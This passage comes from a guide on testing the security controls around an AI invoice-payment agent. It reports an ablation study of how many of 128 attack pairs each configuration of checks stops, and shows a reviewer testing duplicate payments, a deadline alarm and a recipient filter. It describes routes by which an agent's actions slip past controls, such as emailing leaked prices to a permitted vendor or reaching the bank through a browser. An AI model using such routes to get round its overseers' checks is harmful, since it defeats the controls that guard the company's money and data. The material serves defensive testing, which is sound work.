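| Configuration | Attacks with a harmful effect | Fault and setting pairs stopped, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 0 |
| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% | 4 |
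| Policy check plus the source of each value | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the final action | 81.3% | 24 |
| Gateway checks plus permit for the final action | 65.6% | 44 |
| Full system | 0% | 128 |

The strongest incomplete configuration stopped 44 of the 128 pairs, which is the sum of the two rows above it. This suggests that combining the controls stopped little beyond what each could stop alone. The other 84 pairs (65.6%) got through.

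The suite includes legitimate work because a system that refused everything would also have no harmful effects. The full system completed all 700 ordinary tasks. It referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further checks because they used an outside value that nobody had vouched for.

Zheng and Yang then removed one check at a time and ran one attack for each of the 128 pairs. Ignoring the source of values let 24 attacks through, and so did leaving one route to the effect unguarded. Removing replay protection let eight through. Removing the rule that permissions must never grow let none through, because other checks stopped the same attacks.

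A company that saw that last result might delete the rule as useless, but the attack could return if the company later weakened one of the other checks. Removing checks two at a time would show which ones block the same attacks, though even the 17 removals in the study would make 136 pairs to test.

Zheng and Yang work for a security company and wrote both the system and the tests. They don't claim that the 32 classes are exhaustive or that the results estimate real attack rates. The 2,560 attacks were not independent, so the lack of failures doesn't put an upper limit of about 0.12% on the failure rate, as it would for independent tests. The 20 variations of a fault share one design, and every count in the last column is a multiple of four, as it would be if a fault got through in all four settings or in none. The suite is therefore closer to 32 tests than to 2,560. It provides good evidence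 that the checks do what their designers intended, but little about faults that nobody included.

The invoice company can use the same method in a test account. For every attack marked "prevented", the reviewer runs the attack, switches off the check that should stop it, and runs it again. If the second attempt also fails, either another check stopped it or the test never reached the original check. The reviewer has to find out which before accepting the result.

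### Reviewing three cells

Suppose the company gives the reviewer these three entries.

One entry in the list is that the ledger prevents the same invoice from being paid twice. To test this, the reviewer lets the test bank make a payment, stops the ledger's software before the reply arrives, restarts it and has the agent ask again. Only one payment appears. The reviewer then makes the test bank ignore idempotency keys and repeats the attack, and the bank pays twice. The entry is correct, but it has to state that it depends on the bank honouring these keys, and how long the bank honours them.

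The reviewer also submits one bill twice, and a clerk records it as two invoices. The ledger pays both, as its rules allow. This attack needs a separate entry on the list, because only the clerk could have stopped it. The company can add a check for duplicate bills, or name someone to accept the possible loss.

One entry on the list is an agent leaving a due invoice unpaid, which the deadline alarm is meant to detect. When the test agent ignores an invoice, the finance staff get an alert two days before the due date and can still pay by hand, so the alarm works. The reviewer then switches off the scheduled program that raises the alarm, and nobody notices for a week. The entry fails the review until the company adds a second alert for when the program doesn't report a successful run.

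The list marks "send vendor records to an outsider" as prevented by the monitor's check on recipients, which allows email only to addresses in the vendor records. To test this, the reviewer puts an invented price in one vendor's record and has the test agent email it to another vendor. The message arrives because the second vendor is a permitted recipient.

"Prevented" is therefore true for strangers but not for other suppliers. The company could replace the free text with fixed notices and have the runtime fill in the blanks from the ledger. If it wants to keep the free text, a manager has to accept the risk. A leaked price has no obvious maximum cost, so the entry should list the information that could leak.

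### When to review again

A review applies to the system as it was when it was tested. Zheng and Yang treat policies, and the rules for converting one value into another, as security code, so a change to either should trigger a review and new tests. Their system also rejects permits issued under an older policy, so a long-running task may need new approval.

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new argument for an old one | Its row of the table, every path to the same effects, and any catalogue entry ruled out because the agent lacked such a tool |
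| A new credential | What the service lets its holder do, whether the spending cap still covers all payments, and whether any payment can avoid the ledger |
| A new shared service | The tables of all the agents that use it, taken together |
| A new limit, policy or conversion rule | Every "prevented" entry that depends on it |
| A new version of a protocol or parser | Any model-checking results and the tests with malformed messages |
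| A new model | The measured failure rates; entries based on the worst case stay the same |
| The departure of a named owner | Every accepted or excluded risk under that person's name |
| A new catalogue edition or a serious incident elsewhere | The comparison with known attacks |

Adding a tool means checking the existing rules as well as adding a row to the list. If the company gives the invoice agent a web browser, the agent may be able to log in to the bank's website or fill in a supplier's form, so the rules for payments and email have to cover the browser too. Zheng and Yang recommend testing which effects an agent can produce, because a list of registered tools won't show routes like these.

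Some changes happen outside the company. The bank might keep idempotency keys for less time, or the firm that hosts the vendor database might add a feature to its lookup. Nobody at the company has to approve these changes, so the reviewer should also repeat the most important tests on a fixed schedule.
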